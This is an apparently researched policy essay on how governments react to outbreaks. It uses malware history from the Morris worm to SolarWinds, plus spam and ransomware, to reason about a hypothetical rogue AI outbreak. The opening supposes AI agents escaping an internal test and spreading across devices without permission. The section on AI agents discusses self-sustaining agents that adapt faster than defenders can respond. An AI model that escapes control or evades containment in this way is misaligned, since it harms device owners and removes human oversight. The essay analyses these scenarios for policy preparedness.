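Suppose an AI company's agents escape from an internal test and spread for five months across cheap internet-connected devices. They slightly slow many of the devices and run up bills for a few thousand owners. The company notices the outbreak in the second month and announces it in the fifth. Such an outbreak would fit most of Birkland's criteria poorly.

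The outbreak would not spread suddenly, but the public would learn about it in a single day. Suddenness matters to Birkland because it makes people realize all at once that there is a problem, so a dramatic announcement might serve as the event even if the spread was slow. Outbreaks would be rare at first, but perhaps not by the fifth.

The harm criterion is the easiest to meet, because a warning of future harm is enough. A few thousand inflated bills would be a minor harm, but agents surviving for five months without anyone's permission would be evidence that more capable ones could do much worse.

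The outbreak's harm would probably not be concentrated enough to meet Birkland's definition. Kingdon observed that air crashes attract more attention than car crashes, even though flying is safer, because so many people die in one place. The owners of the infected devices would be scattered across many countries, and most would not know they were affected. Birkland's definition also covers harm concentrated in a community of interest, so the outbreak would be concentrated enough if nearly all the devices belonged to hospitals, say, or to customers of one brand.

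The outbreak would most clearly fail the criterion of simultaneous knowledge, because the company would know about it three months before the public. The company could use that time to prepare its explanation and speak privately to officials. Groups that oppose change after a disaster often try to slow the debate until people are thinking about costs instead of the danger, and the company could already have its estimates of those costs ready. But the concealment could itself become a scandal, which would give the public a sudden event and an obvious culprit.

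DeLeo and colleagues applied the same test to COVID-19 and got nearly the same result. The pandemic was harmful and relatively rare, but it was not sudden or confined to one place, and officials knew about it before the public did. It still dominated Congress and the news for months because it killed more than two million people in little over a year, so it gives little reason to expect the same response to a slow AI outbreak.

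Statistics can also draw officials' attention to a slow problem. In the outbreak that DeLeo and colleagues examined, avian flu never infected more than 120 people a year, but American policymakers revised emergency arrangements and vaccine liability laws without a pandemic. In their statistical model, roughly eight more human cases in a quarter were associated with about a third more entries on emerging diseases in the Congressional Record. This kind of preparation depends on somebody publishing a trusted count, as the World Health Organization did for avian flu. For a rogue AI outbreak, someone would have to count infected machines, and a company that kept quiet for three months would withhold the early figures when they were most useful.

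Even with a good count, Downs would expect interest to fade. He thought problems went through his cycle when they hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were no longer exciting. An outbreak on cheap devices would meet the first two conditions from the start and the third once journalists had nothing new to report.

### When outbreaks repeat

To see how fading attention interacts with repeated outbreaks, suppose that a first outbreak draws one unit of attention, which halves every four weeks. After twelve weeks, an eighth of it is left.

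Suppose another outbreak follows every four weeks. Attention just after each one equals the new attention it draws plus half the level just after the previous one. If every outbreak draws one unit of new attention, the level climbs from 1 towards 2. If people habituate, so that each outbreak draws less new attention than the last, the level rises less or not at all, and eventually falls.

| Outbreak | Equal notice each time | Each draws 80% of the last | Each draws half of the last |
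|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Third | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.75 |
| Fourth | 1.88 | 1.16 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 1.94 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Suppose legislators act only when attention passes 1.6. If every outbreak draws equal notice, they act at the third, eight weeks after the first. In the other two cases they never act. Whether repeated outbreaks raise or lower the pressure to act therefore depends on habituation, and even mild habituation can lower it. When each outbreak draws 80% of the notice of the last, attention after the fifth is slightly below its level after the first. Spacing also matters, because attention would never rise above about 1.14 if equally noticed outbreaks came every 12 weeks instead of every four.

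The numbers are invented, and real attention does not decay so neatly. The model also leaves out institutions, which can outlast public attention, so a single successful push could matter for decades. But it shows why the first outbreak may be the best opportunity. If each outbreak draws half the attention of the last, the third draws only a quarter as much as the first, and campaigners who are still drafting their proposal by then have missed the period of greatest attention.

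Legislatures seldom pass a major law within 12 weeks, and by then seven-eighths of the attention to a single outbreak would have faded. An agency that already has the power to give orders can move faster. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing reactor licences without needing Congress to act, but few governments have comparable powers over AI developers.

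## What did governments do after the large malware outbreaks?

Malware that spreads by itself is the nearest precedent for a rogue AI outbreak, and governments have dealt with it since 1988. After most large outbreaks, somebody set up a group to share information, and sometimes a court convicted the malware's author. Rules that made products harder to infect were rarer and usually took years.

### The Morris worm and ILOVEYOU

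On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It damaged no files, but it made so many copies that machines became very slow. The usual figure for its spread, repeated in the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018), is 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the network.

That figure was little better than a guess, and nobody was responsible for counting infected machines. According to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, the figure reportedly came from MIT, which thought that 10% of its own machines were infected. Somebody then applied that share to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected, with losses of $100,000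 to $10 million.

University programmers did most of the work of stopping the worm, and government staff played a small part. Within two days, a group at Berkeley had posted fixes for both software flaws the worm exploited, and by the second evening most sites were clear. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the messages explaining how to fix the problem.

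About two weeks after the outbreak, the Defense Department's research agency founded the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). It had five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call, but it had "no authority", as GAO put it, and could only make recommendations. A month after the worm, several software suppliers had reportedly still not sent customers the fixes. That winter, intruders broke into two research centres through a different flaw, for which Berkeley had published a patch in October. Staff at one centre had missed a computer when installing the patch, and the other centre's supplier had not issued it.

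Prosecuting Morris took longer. No federal law mentioned viruses, and GAO doubted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 clearly covered a program that could arrive by email and merely slowed a machine down. But in January 1990 Morris became the first person convicted by a jury under the act, and the judge sentenced him to probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. Congress rewrote the act in 1994 to cover harmful code more directly, but did not require companies to fix their software or users to install the fixes.

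The ILOVEYOU virus of 4 May 2000 exposed a bigger gap in the law. It arrived as an email attachment that, when opened, sent copies of itself to everyone in the user's address book. *Cyber Laws Emerge, but Slowly* (Computerworld, 2000) put the damage at more than $8 billion, and *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment* (Ryu, 2000) put it at $10 billion. Both totals are rough, since much of the cost was staff time that few organizations would have recorded.

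Private companies were again faster than the government. According to Government Executive's *Watchdog criticizes federal response to e-mail virus* (2000), an information-sharing centre run by financial firms spotted the virus at 3 a.m. and warned its members at once. The FBI's equivalent issued a notice at 11 a.m. but gave no advice on handling the virus until 10 p.m. Only seven of the 20 federal agencies GAO interviewed escaped widespread infection. A GAO director blamed "a lack of coordinated oversight", much the same complaint his office had made in 1989.

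Investigators soon suspected Onel de Guzman, a 23-year-old computing student in Manila, but the Philippines had no law against computer crime. They tried to use a 1998 law on the misuse of credit cards and passwords, but a senior justice official ruled that it did not apply, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*. In late June they charged him anyway with theft and card fraud. The Department of Justice dropped the case in August, as Cutler (2000) reported in *Philippines / Cyber Law*.

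By then, President Joseph Estrada had signed the Electronic Commerce Act, on 14 June, under pressure from foreign and domestic criticism. People who spread viruses now faced up to three years in prison and a fine of at least $2,350, according to Nando Times' *Philippine president signs e-commerce law* (2000), but the law could not apply to what de Guzman had already done. Estrada was able to sign it only six weeks after the outbreak because, according to Cutler, the bill had already been before the Philippine Congress for four years, which makes the law a nearly pure example of Kingdon's policy window.

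### Repair by a company, then by volunteers

Code Red infected web servers running Microsoft's software in July 2001. CAIDA, a research centre in San Diego that measures internet traffic, counted about 359,000 infected machines in less than 14 hours. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The worm then directed the infected machines to flood the White House website with traffic. It targeted a fixed numerical address, so the site's operators moved the site to another one. In September a second worm, Nimda, spread by email, through infected websites and through back doors that a version of Code Red had left open.

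Investigators never publicly identified either worm's author, and no important law followed. The FBI and Microsoft urged owners to install the patch. Pressure from customers had more effect. It came after the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all Microsoft staff to put security ahead of new features. The company halted most work on Windows for roughly two months while about 8,500 engineers took security training and searched the code for flaws. Two more large worms spread in 2003, and in 2004 Microsoft released a major update that turned on the firewall in Windows XP by default.

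This was probably the most effective fix after any of these outbreaks, although no government had ordered it. A flaw found in 2008 was the first in Windows for several years that a worm could easily exploit, according to a Microsoft security report cited in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). That study was written for the Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 of the people involved.

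Conficker, which exploited that flaw, appeared on 21 November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft released a patch. Estimates of the number of machines it infected range from five million to 15 million. Each infected machine tried to contact 250 new web addresses every day for instructions. Conficker's author needed to register only one of those addresses to command millions of computers, so defenders had to block all 250.

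Researchers worked out the formula that generated the addresses Conficker contacted for updates. Microsoft, academics, antivirus companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, announced it on 12 February 2009, and began registering the addresses before the author could. Four days later a new version appeared that could receive updates without contacting an address at all. The next version chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread across more than 100 national domains such as China's .cn. The volunteers had less than three weeks to persuade the managers of those domains to help, and nearly all the managers cooperated. In March the group missed two addresses, and the author used them to upgrade some of the infected machines. In April the botnet installed fake antivirus software for a few weeks, and The Rendon Group found no sign that the author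 used it again.

American agencies followed the work through personal contacts but contributed little. In May 2009 President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" and complained that no single official oversaw cybersecurity across the government. GAO had asked for central direction of internet security twenty years earlier.

The volunteers regarded clean-up as their biggest failure. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected after six years. They compared 62 countries and found no visible effect from the national centres that some had set up to help internet providers warn customers and clean their computers. Differences between countries had more to do with technological development and how many people used unlicensed software. Infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced computers running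 Windows XP.

This does not quite prove that such centres are useless. Staff at the German centre told Asghari and colleagues that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened, and some internet providers may have decided that a botnet nobody could command was not worth cleaning up. If so, by cutting the author off from the botnet, the volunteers made it easier for everyone else to tolerate the infections.

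### Mirai and the password laws

Mirai spread among home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying about 60 common factory-set usernames and passwords. At its peak it controlled roughly 600,000 devices. On 21 October 2016, somebody used Mirai-infected devices to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic. Many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for much of the day.

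In December 2017, three young Americans pleaded guilty to creating Mirai, and a judge later gave them probation. Arresting them could not stop Mirai, because they had published the code three weeks before the attack on Dyn and other people were already running their own versions.

Legislators targeted weak default passwords on connected devices. A California law of September 2018, in force since January 2020, requires makers of these devices to include reasonable security features. For devices that people can log in to over the internet, a maker can comply by giving each one a different password or forcing the owner to set a new one. Britain tried a voluntary code in 2018, found that too few manufacturers followed it, and passed an act in December 2022. Since April 2024, that act has banned easily guessed default passwords and required companies to state how long they will provide security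 updates. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Unlike most responses to malware, these laws bind the companies that caused the weakness. But they do nothing about devices people already own, and a camera with a strong password can still have a flaw in its software. Off-brand products like the $55 TV boxes in Anthropic's experiment are also hard to police when their makers are abroad and sell through online marketplaces.

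### WannaCry, NotPetya and retaliation

Two malware epidemics in 2017 turned out to be the work of governments. The first, WannaCry, began on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. Britain's National Health Service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The worm used an attack tool that somebody had taken from the US National Security Agency and published. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months before the outbreak. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm tried to contact before doing anything else. The worm shut down if the address responded.

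NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used to file taxes. It spread through company networks, including those of multinational firms with offices in Ukraine, and made data unrecoverable. The Danish shipping group Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. The commonly cited total of $10 billion is a White House estimate.

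Governments responded mainly by naming the culprits and punishing them. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry after seven months, and Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya after nearly eight. The United States sanctioned Russian agencies and officials in March 2018. That September, it sanctioned a North Korean programmer and the company he worked for, and brought criminal charges against him. The European Union imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks in July 2020, three years after the two outbreaks, and the sanctions covered both. That October, the United States charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and other attacks, but none is known to have appeared in an American court.

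Members of Congress made a serious attempt to deal with one cause of WannaCry, American agencies' practice of keeping software flaws secret in order to exploit them. Five days after the outbreak began, they introduced a bill to regulate when agencies may do this. The bill never passed. The White House published its own rules for these decisions in November 2017, but a later president could change them.

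Attribution also mattered to insurers, because Merck's property policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action". The insurers argued that they owed nothing if Russia had attacked Ukraine and Merck was a bystander. New Jersey courts sided with Merck in 2021 and 2023, ruling that the exclusion was about conventional war, and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required new and renewed cyber policies in its market to exclude war and any state-backed attack that seriously impairs a country's ability to function. This binding rule is clearly linked to NotPetya, but it leaves more of the loss with the victims.

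### SolarWinds and a board that lasted three years

The SolarWinds compromise is comparable to NotPetya because both entered through a software update. Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed it, and the intruders went on to exploit around 100 companies and nine federal agencies. It was not an epidemic, since the malware did not copy itself and its operators chose whom to spy on. The security firm FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020.

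The United States imposed sanctions four months later. On 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required federal agencies to adopt stronger login checks, encrypt their data and keep better records of activity on their networks. It also aimed to make the government's software suppliers follow secure development practices. SolarWinds was not the only cause, since ransomware had shut down the Colonial Pipeline five days earlier. The order came quickly partly because it needed no vote in Congress, but it can also be undone without one. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its requirement that agencies collect signed security statements from their suppliers, and left each agency to decide what to ask for.

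The order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents, much as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. The board began work in February 2022, with members from government and private companies but no power to compel anyone to give evidence. Biden had ordered it to examine SolarWinds first, but it reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, instead. In its most forceful report, in 2024, the board criticized Microsoft's security culture after Chinese hackers had read American officials' email.

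The new Trump administration dismissed all 15 advisory members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks, Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The dismissal memo ended memberships across several advisory committees and referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's revival, MeriTalk reported. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) considered the board vital but thought the administration could improve on the original design.

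Downs expected the agencies that governments set up during a burst of alarm to outlast it. CERT fits his prediction, since its coordination centre still operates at Carnegie Mellon. But the review board, which embarrassed powerful organizations and had no statute to protect it, lasted just under three years.

### How long the responses took

The table measures most delays from the start of the outbreak. For Mirai the starting point is the attack on Dyn, and for SolarWinds it is the public disclosure.

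| Case | Response | Delay | Kind | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | First emergency response team | 2 weeks | Coordination | Nobody |
| Morris worm | Conviction of the author | 15 months | Prosecution | One man |
| ILOVEYOU | Philippine computer crime law | 6 weeks | Prosecution | Future offenders |
| Code Red and Nimda | Microsoft's security drive | 6 months | Voluntary repair | Microsoft, by choice |
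| Conficker | Volunteer working group | 12 weeks | Coordination | Nobody |
| Mirai | Guilty pleas | 14 months | Prosecution | Three men |
| Mirai | Californian device law in force | 3 years | Product duty | Device makers |
| Mirai | British device law in force | 7½ years | Product duty | Makers, importers and sellers |
| WannaCry | US sanctions and charges | 16 months | Retaliation | A programmer and a company |
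| NotPetya | US sanctions | 9 months | Retaliation | Russian agencies and officials |
| SolarWinds | US sanctions | 4 months | Retaliation | Russian companies and officials |
| SolarWinds | Executive order | 5 months | Product duty, through purchasing | Federal agencies and suppliers |
| SolarWinds | Cyber Safety Review Board | 14 months | Coordination | Nobody |

Coordination was usually quick because it needed nobody's permission, which also meant it wasn't binding. Binding measures were usually slower, and the two device laws took the longest. The exceptions were the Philippine act, which was quick because a bill was already waiting, and the executive order, which was quick because the president already had the power to issue it. Neither the waiting bill nor the existing power had much to do with how bad the incident was.

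Suppliers usually patched the specific flaw, often before the worm appeared. Suppliers and their customers much less often fixed the underlying weakness, such as owners not installing patches, products shipping with a known password or companies trusting every update they receive. By a fairly strict count, two of the eight cases led to lasting fixes of that kind, namely Microsoft's security drive and the device laws. Two others led to partial fixes. After ILOVEYOU, Microsoft changed its Outlook email program in 2000 to block dangerous attachments, and parts of Biden's order after SolarWinds survive. Slow patching helped Code Red spread in 2001, Conficker in 2008 and WannaCry in 2017.

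### Did the costliest outbreak bring the most reform?

NotPetya did not lead to the strongest rules, although its estimated damage of $10 billion is the highest of the eight outbreaks, or tied with the highest estimate for ILOVEYOU. Neither the United States nor Britain responded with a binding rule on the security of software updates, and three years later Russian spies used a software update to get into the American government. Ukraine passed a general cybersecurity law in October 2017, but the bill had been in its parliament since 2015. The European Union adopted broad rules that cover suppliers in 2022 and 2024, but by then officials had many other attacks in mind.

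Mirai's best-known attack disrupted websites for only a day but led to two laws aimed directly at its method, and SolarWinds led to an executive order within five months despite destroying almost nothing. The eight cases are strong evidence against the idea that a sufficiently expensive outbreak will force governments to act. However, there are too few cases, and the damage estimates are too poor, to rule out a weak link between cost and reform.

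A defender of that idea could reply that the location of the damage matters more than the total. NotPetya hit Ukraine hardest, and elsewhere it hit large companies that could absorb the loss or claim on insurance, while SolarWinds hit the government that then wrote the rules. This is plausible, but it does not explain the response to Mirai, which mainly inconvenienced the public. Mirai gave reformers an easier case to make because the remedy was cheap and easy to understand. After NotPetya, governments had a hostile state to punish, and sanctions cost their own industries far less than new duties on software would have. They would not have that option after an AI outbreak with no state behind it, although officials might still look for a foreign culprit.

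### Where AI agents would differ

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) says that cybersecurity governance began the day after the Morris worm, and advises officials to build monitoring and containment procedures for AI before an equivalent event. That is sensible, but the worms behaved in fixed ways, which gave defenders an advantage they might lack against self-sustaining agents. Code Red attacked one IP address, WannaCry checked for one web address, and Conficker used a formula to generate its daily list of web addresses. In each case, someone read the program, worked out what it would do next and acted before it did.

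An agent that can plan doesn't follow such a script, as the Toronto worm showed. Conficker changed only when a person rewrote it, which took days or weeks. Its defenders still needed almost three weeks to enlist the operators of more than 100 national domains, so they would struggle against an agent that could change its methods within hours.

People also wrote all the earlier malware, even where investigators never found them, and most of the prosecutions and sanctions in the table depended on finding someone responsible. A self-sustaining agent might have nobody left in charge. This is a smaller change than it seems, because authors have lost control of worms before. On the night of the outbreak, Morris asked a friend to post anonymous instructions for stopping his worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late to help. Convicting Mirai's authors did not disable the copies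 that other people were running.

The larger difference is that the machines still infected with Conficker mostly sat idle once the working group had cut the worm off from its author, so internet providers could neglect them for years with little harm. Self-sustaining agents would stay active, so defenders would have to remove nearly every copy or cut off the computing power and model access that the copies relied on. After Conficker, governments and volunteers did worst at removing copies from privately owned machines.

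## How did spam and ransomware come to be tolerated?

Unlike the idle machines left over from Conficker, spam and ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) do harm every day, yet governments, companies and users have learned to live with both. This happened because almost everyone involved found it cheaper to manage their own share of the harm than to go after the source, not because any government chose it as a policy.

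People begin to tolerate a harm when it is spread thinly among many of them. A nuisance can cost a country billions while taking only a few minutes of each person's week, so few people complain to legislators. Instead, they protect themselves with tools such as spam filters and backups. Because these work, people see less of the harm, even if attacks are multiplying. Firms treat the remaining losses as a routine expense to budget for or insure against. Arrests could change this, but many offenders live in countries that won't extradite them.

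The remaining obstacle is that eradication would cost any one victim more than it would save them. Suppose a gang costs each of 100 banks $2 million a year, and destroying it would cost $50 million. In the first year, the banks together would save $200 million, but a bank acting alone would spend $50 million to save $2 million, and its 99 competitors would benefit for free. A government could act for all of them, but if its voters barely notice the harm, it will have other priorities.

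### A spam law for honest senders

By the time Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, spam made up around half of all email. The act allows businesses to send unsolicited advertising if they identify themselves honestly, give a postal address and stop when a recipient opts out. It gave ordinary recipients no right to sue, and it overrode stricter state laws, including a California law that would have required the recipient's consent first and was due to take effect two weeks later.

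Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national do-not-email list. In June 2004 the commission advised against it, because spammers could use the list to find working addresses. Legitimate marketers obeyed the act, but the worst spammers forged their addresses and sent their messages through hijacked computers. Bill Gates had predicted in January 2004 that spam would be solved within two years, but even after prosecutors convicted some of these spammers, the volume changed little.

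### What spam earned and what it cost

Spam survived because sending it cost almost nothing. *Spamalytics*, a 2008 paper by Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, measured how often spam led to a sale. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a large botnet, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to copies of the advertised pharmacy sites, which recorded each attempt to buy but took no money. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, 350 million messages over 26 days led to 28 sales worth just over $2,700, or roughly one sale per 12 million messages and $8 in revenue per million.

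Hiring a spammer to send a million messages reportedly cost a little under $80 at the time, so a pharmacy that paid that price would have lost heavily. Kanich and colleagues inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising their own business. They estimated that the whole botnet could earn about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam, but warned that extrapolating from so few sales was risky.

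Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. The costs include time wasted on junk, real messages lost in the junk folder, filtering services, and more than five times the server capacity that email would otherwise need (Hern, 2012, *The economics of spam*). In their working paper, Reiley and Rao estimated that society lost about $100 for every dollar of spammers' profit, a ratio three times as high as for car theft and at least 100 times as high as for car pollution.

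These estimates are rough. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), by an economist who discussed the paper at a conference, puts spammers' gains at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1. But no plausible correction would make spam look efficient. In principle, Americans could have paid spammers twice their revenue to stop and still saved more than $19 billion a year, although the offer would have attracted new spammers.

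The $20 billion was roughly $65 per American per year, and much of that reached people indirectly through the costs of the firms that served them. Most people also never saw most of the spam, because email providers blocked the overwhelming majority before it reached even the junk folder, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Filtering costs large providers less per message, which Reiley and Rao think helped concentrate email in a few companies. Those companies had a good commercial reason to improve their filters, but much less reason to pay for a campaign against spammers that would also help their rivals.

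### The McColo shutdown

One attempt to stop spam at its source worked very well for a few weeks. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several large botnets. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75% of the world's spam to them. On 11 November 2008, two companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of what it hosted.

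After the McColo shutdown, Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Other organizations reported falls of anywhere from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thinks the low figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had rejected much of it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) found something similar at one internet provider. On some days before the shutdown, the provider had discarded 900,000 messages because they were addressed to people who did not exist. Afterwards it discarded about 50,000 a day. Simple checks had therefore already been catching much of the spam that vanished, so the provider's customers would have noticed a much smaller change than its engineers did.

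Spam began to rise again within two weeks. eWeek reported that it was back to its old level by February 2009 according to the security company MessageLabs, or by the second half of March according to Google. Google's security staff thought spammers were rebuilding their networks so that no single shutdown could hurt them as much again. If the volume fell by 60% and recovered steadily over four months, the shutdown prevented about a tenth of a year's spam.

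Later efforts against spam did better. In 2011, Microsoft and American marshals seized the servers of Rustock, then one of the largest spam botnets. Researchers also traced payments for most goods sold through spam to a handful of banks, which gave card companies a better target than the spammers' servers. Security companies estimate that spam fell from nearly 90% of email around 2009 to about half in the mid-2020s, and filters keep the burden on each user small.

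### Ransomware becomes a national security matter

Ransomware fits the first step less well, because a company that loses its files can lose millions of dollars in a week. Insurance spreads that loss across the many firms that pay yearly premiums, so few face a ruinous bill. A cyber policy typically covers lost income, the cost of restoring systems and sometimes the ransom. American premiums more than doubled in 2021, and insurers began to require backups and stronger login checks, which improved security at the firms they covered. But paying a ransom also funds attacks on other firms, and a victim that refuses to pay bears the whole cost while future victims share the benefit.

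Ransomware had been growing for years, partly because cryptocurrency made large ransoms easier to collect and Russia was unwilling to pursue gangs that attacked foreigners. On 7 May 2021, a gang called DarkSide encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the American East Coast. The intruders got in with the password to an old remote-access account that required no second login check. Colonial shut the pipeline down as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers rushed to buy petrol, and thousands of filling stations ran dry before the pipeline restarted on 12 May.

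For a few months, presidents dealt with ransomware themselves. The Justice Department told prosecutors to coordinate ransomware cases centrally, as they did terrorism cases, and in June it recovered about half the value of the ransom. President Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure and said they should be off limits to attack. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of another gang, REvil. The following month it invaded Ukraine, and cooperation with the United States collapsed.

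The quickest binding measures came from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is best known for screening airline passengers but was also responsible for pipeline security. Until then, it had issued only voluntary guidelines for pipelines. Three weeks after the attack, it ordered the most important pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to the government within 12 hours, later extended to 24, and to name somebody responsible for cybersecurity. In July 2021 it ordered them to adopt specific protections and prepare recovery plans. The operators complained that some of the rules were impractical, and a year later the TSA gave them more freedom in how to meet its goals. Like the nuclear regulator after Three Mile Island, the agency could act quickly because it already had the power to give orders. Each directive lasts only a year unless the agency renews it, and the TSA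 did not propose permanent rules until November 2024.

### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

Congress took ten months to pass a broader law. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, signed on 15 March 2022, requires companies in critical industries to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. The law left CISA to decide which companies and incidents to cover.

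In April 2024, CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule that would cover about 316,000 organizations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Businesses objected to its breadth, cost and overlap with other reporting duties. Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026) reports that CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, set itself a target of May 2026, and then had to postpone its public meetings from spring to June because its parent department's funding had lapsed.

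CISA missed the September target too, and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, almost five years after Congress passed the law. Colonial Pipeline created an opportunity that lasted long enough for Congress to pass a law, but by the time CISA had to settle the details, the companies facing the costs were following the issue much more closely than the public was.

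### How much ransomware is there?

Without mandatory reporting, the best-known figures come from two incomplete sources. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, adds up payments to wallets it has linked to ransomware gangs worldwide. The FBI counts complaints that victims choose to file with its Internet Crime Complaint Center.

| Year | Ransoms traced by Chainalysis | Complaints to the FBI | Losses in those complaints |
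|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, later raised to $1.25 billion | 2,825 | $59.6 million |
| 2024 | $892 million | 3,156 | Just over $12 million |
| 2025 | About $820 million so far | 3,611 | $32.3 million |

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) gives the complaint total for 2025, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the losses from those complaints. On those figures, ransomware accounts for less than 0.2% of the cybercrime losses that victims reported to the FBI.

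That share is misleadingly small. *FBI releases annual IC3 crime report* (2021) explains that the FBI's ransomware losses leave out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside repair teams, as well as anything that victims report only to a field office. Many victims report nothing. When the FBI infiltrated the ransomware gang Hive, it found that only about 20% of Hive's victims had gone to law enforcement, according to the FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2023* (2024). The American casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay a ransom in 2023 and estimated its damages at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. That is more than the FBI's total for all ransomware losses that year.

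Chainalysis's totals omit such damage too, and they rise as the company identifies more wallets. Its first figure for 2024 was $813 million. It expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026), so the apparent fall since 2024 may disappear. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, a rival company, traced about $850 million in ransoms in 2025 and found little change from the year before.

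Attacks can multiply while total ransom payments hold steady, because a smaller share of victims pay. Someone who followed only the payments would then think the problem was under control. The Record reports that the number of victims claimed by gangs grew by 50% in 2025, while the share who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Gangs sometimes invent victims or list old ones again, so the true growth may be smaller. The typical payment also rose, from under $13,000 to nearly $60,000. One attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, did an estimated $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times the value of all the ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year.

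Governments still try to disrupt ransomware gangs. In 2025 American and European authorities arrested leaders of groups that supplied the gangs with malware, seized servers and imposed sanctions on hosting companies that protected criminals. Offenders may also be getting easier to prosecute, since TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* finds that they are spreading into countries that cooperate on extradition. Ransomware is tolerated in the sense that police, insurers and companies work to limit it without expecting to end it.

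### Sensible acceptance and gradual self-deception

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how an organization can come to accept a danger that it should not. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 although engineers had worried for years about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. The boosters' designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had damaged one. They investigated and concluded that there was a safety margin, and NASA kept flying. The damage recurred and sometimes got worse, but each shuttle came back safely, which made further damage look acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them.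 A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance: people gradually come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal. She concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. They compared each flight with the previous few, and hardly ever with the original design, so no single decision looked reckless.

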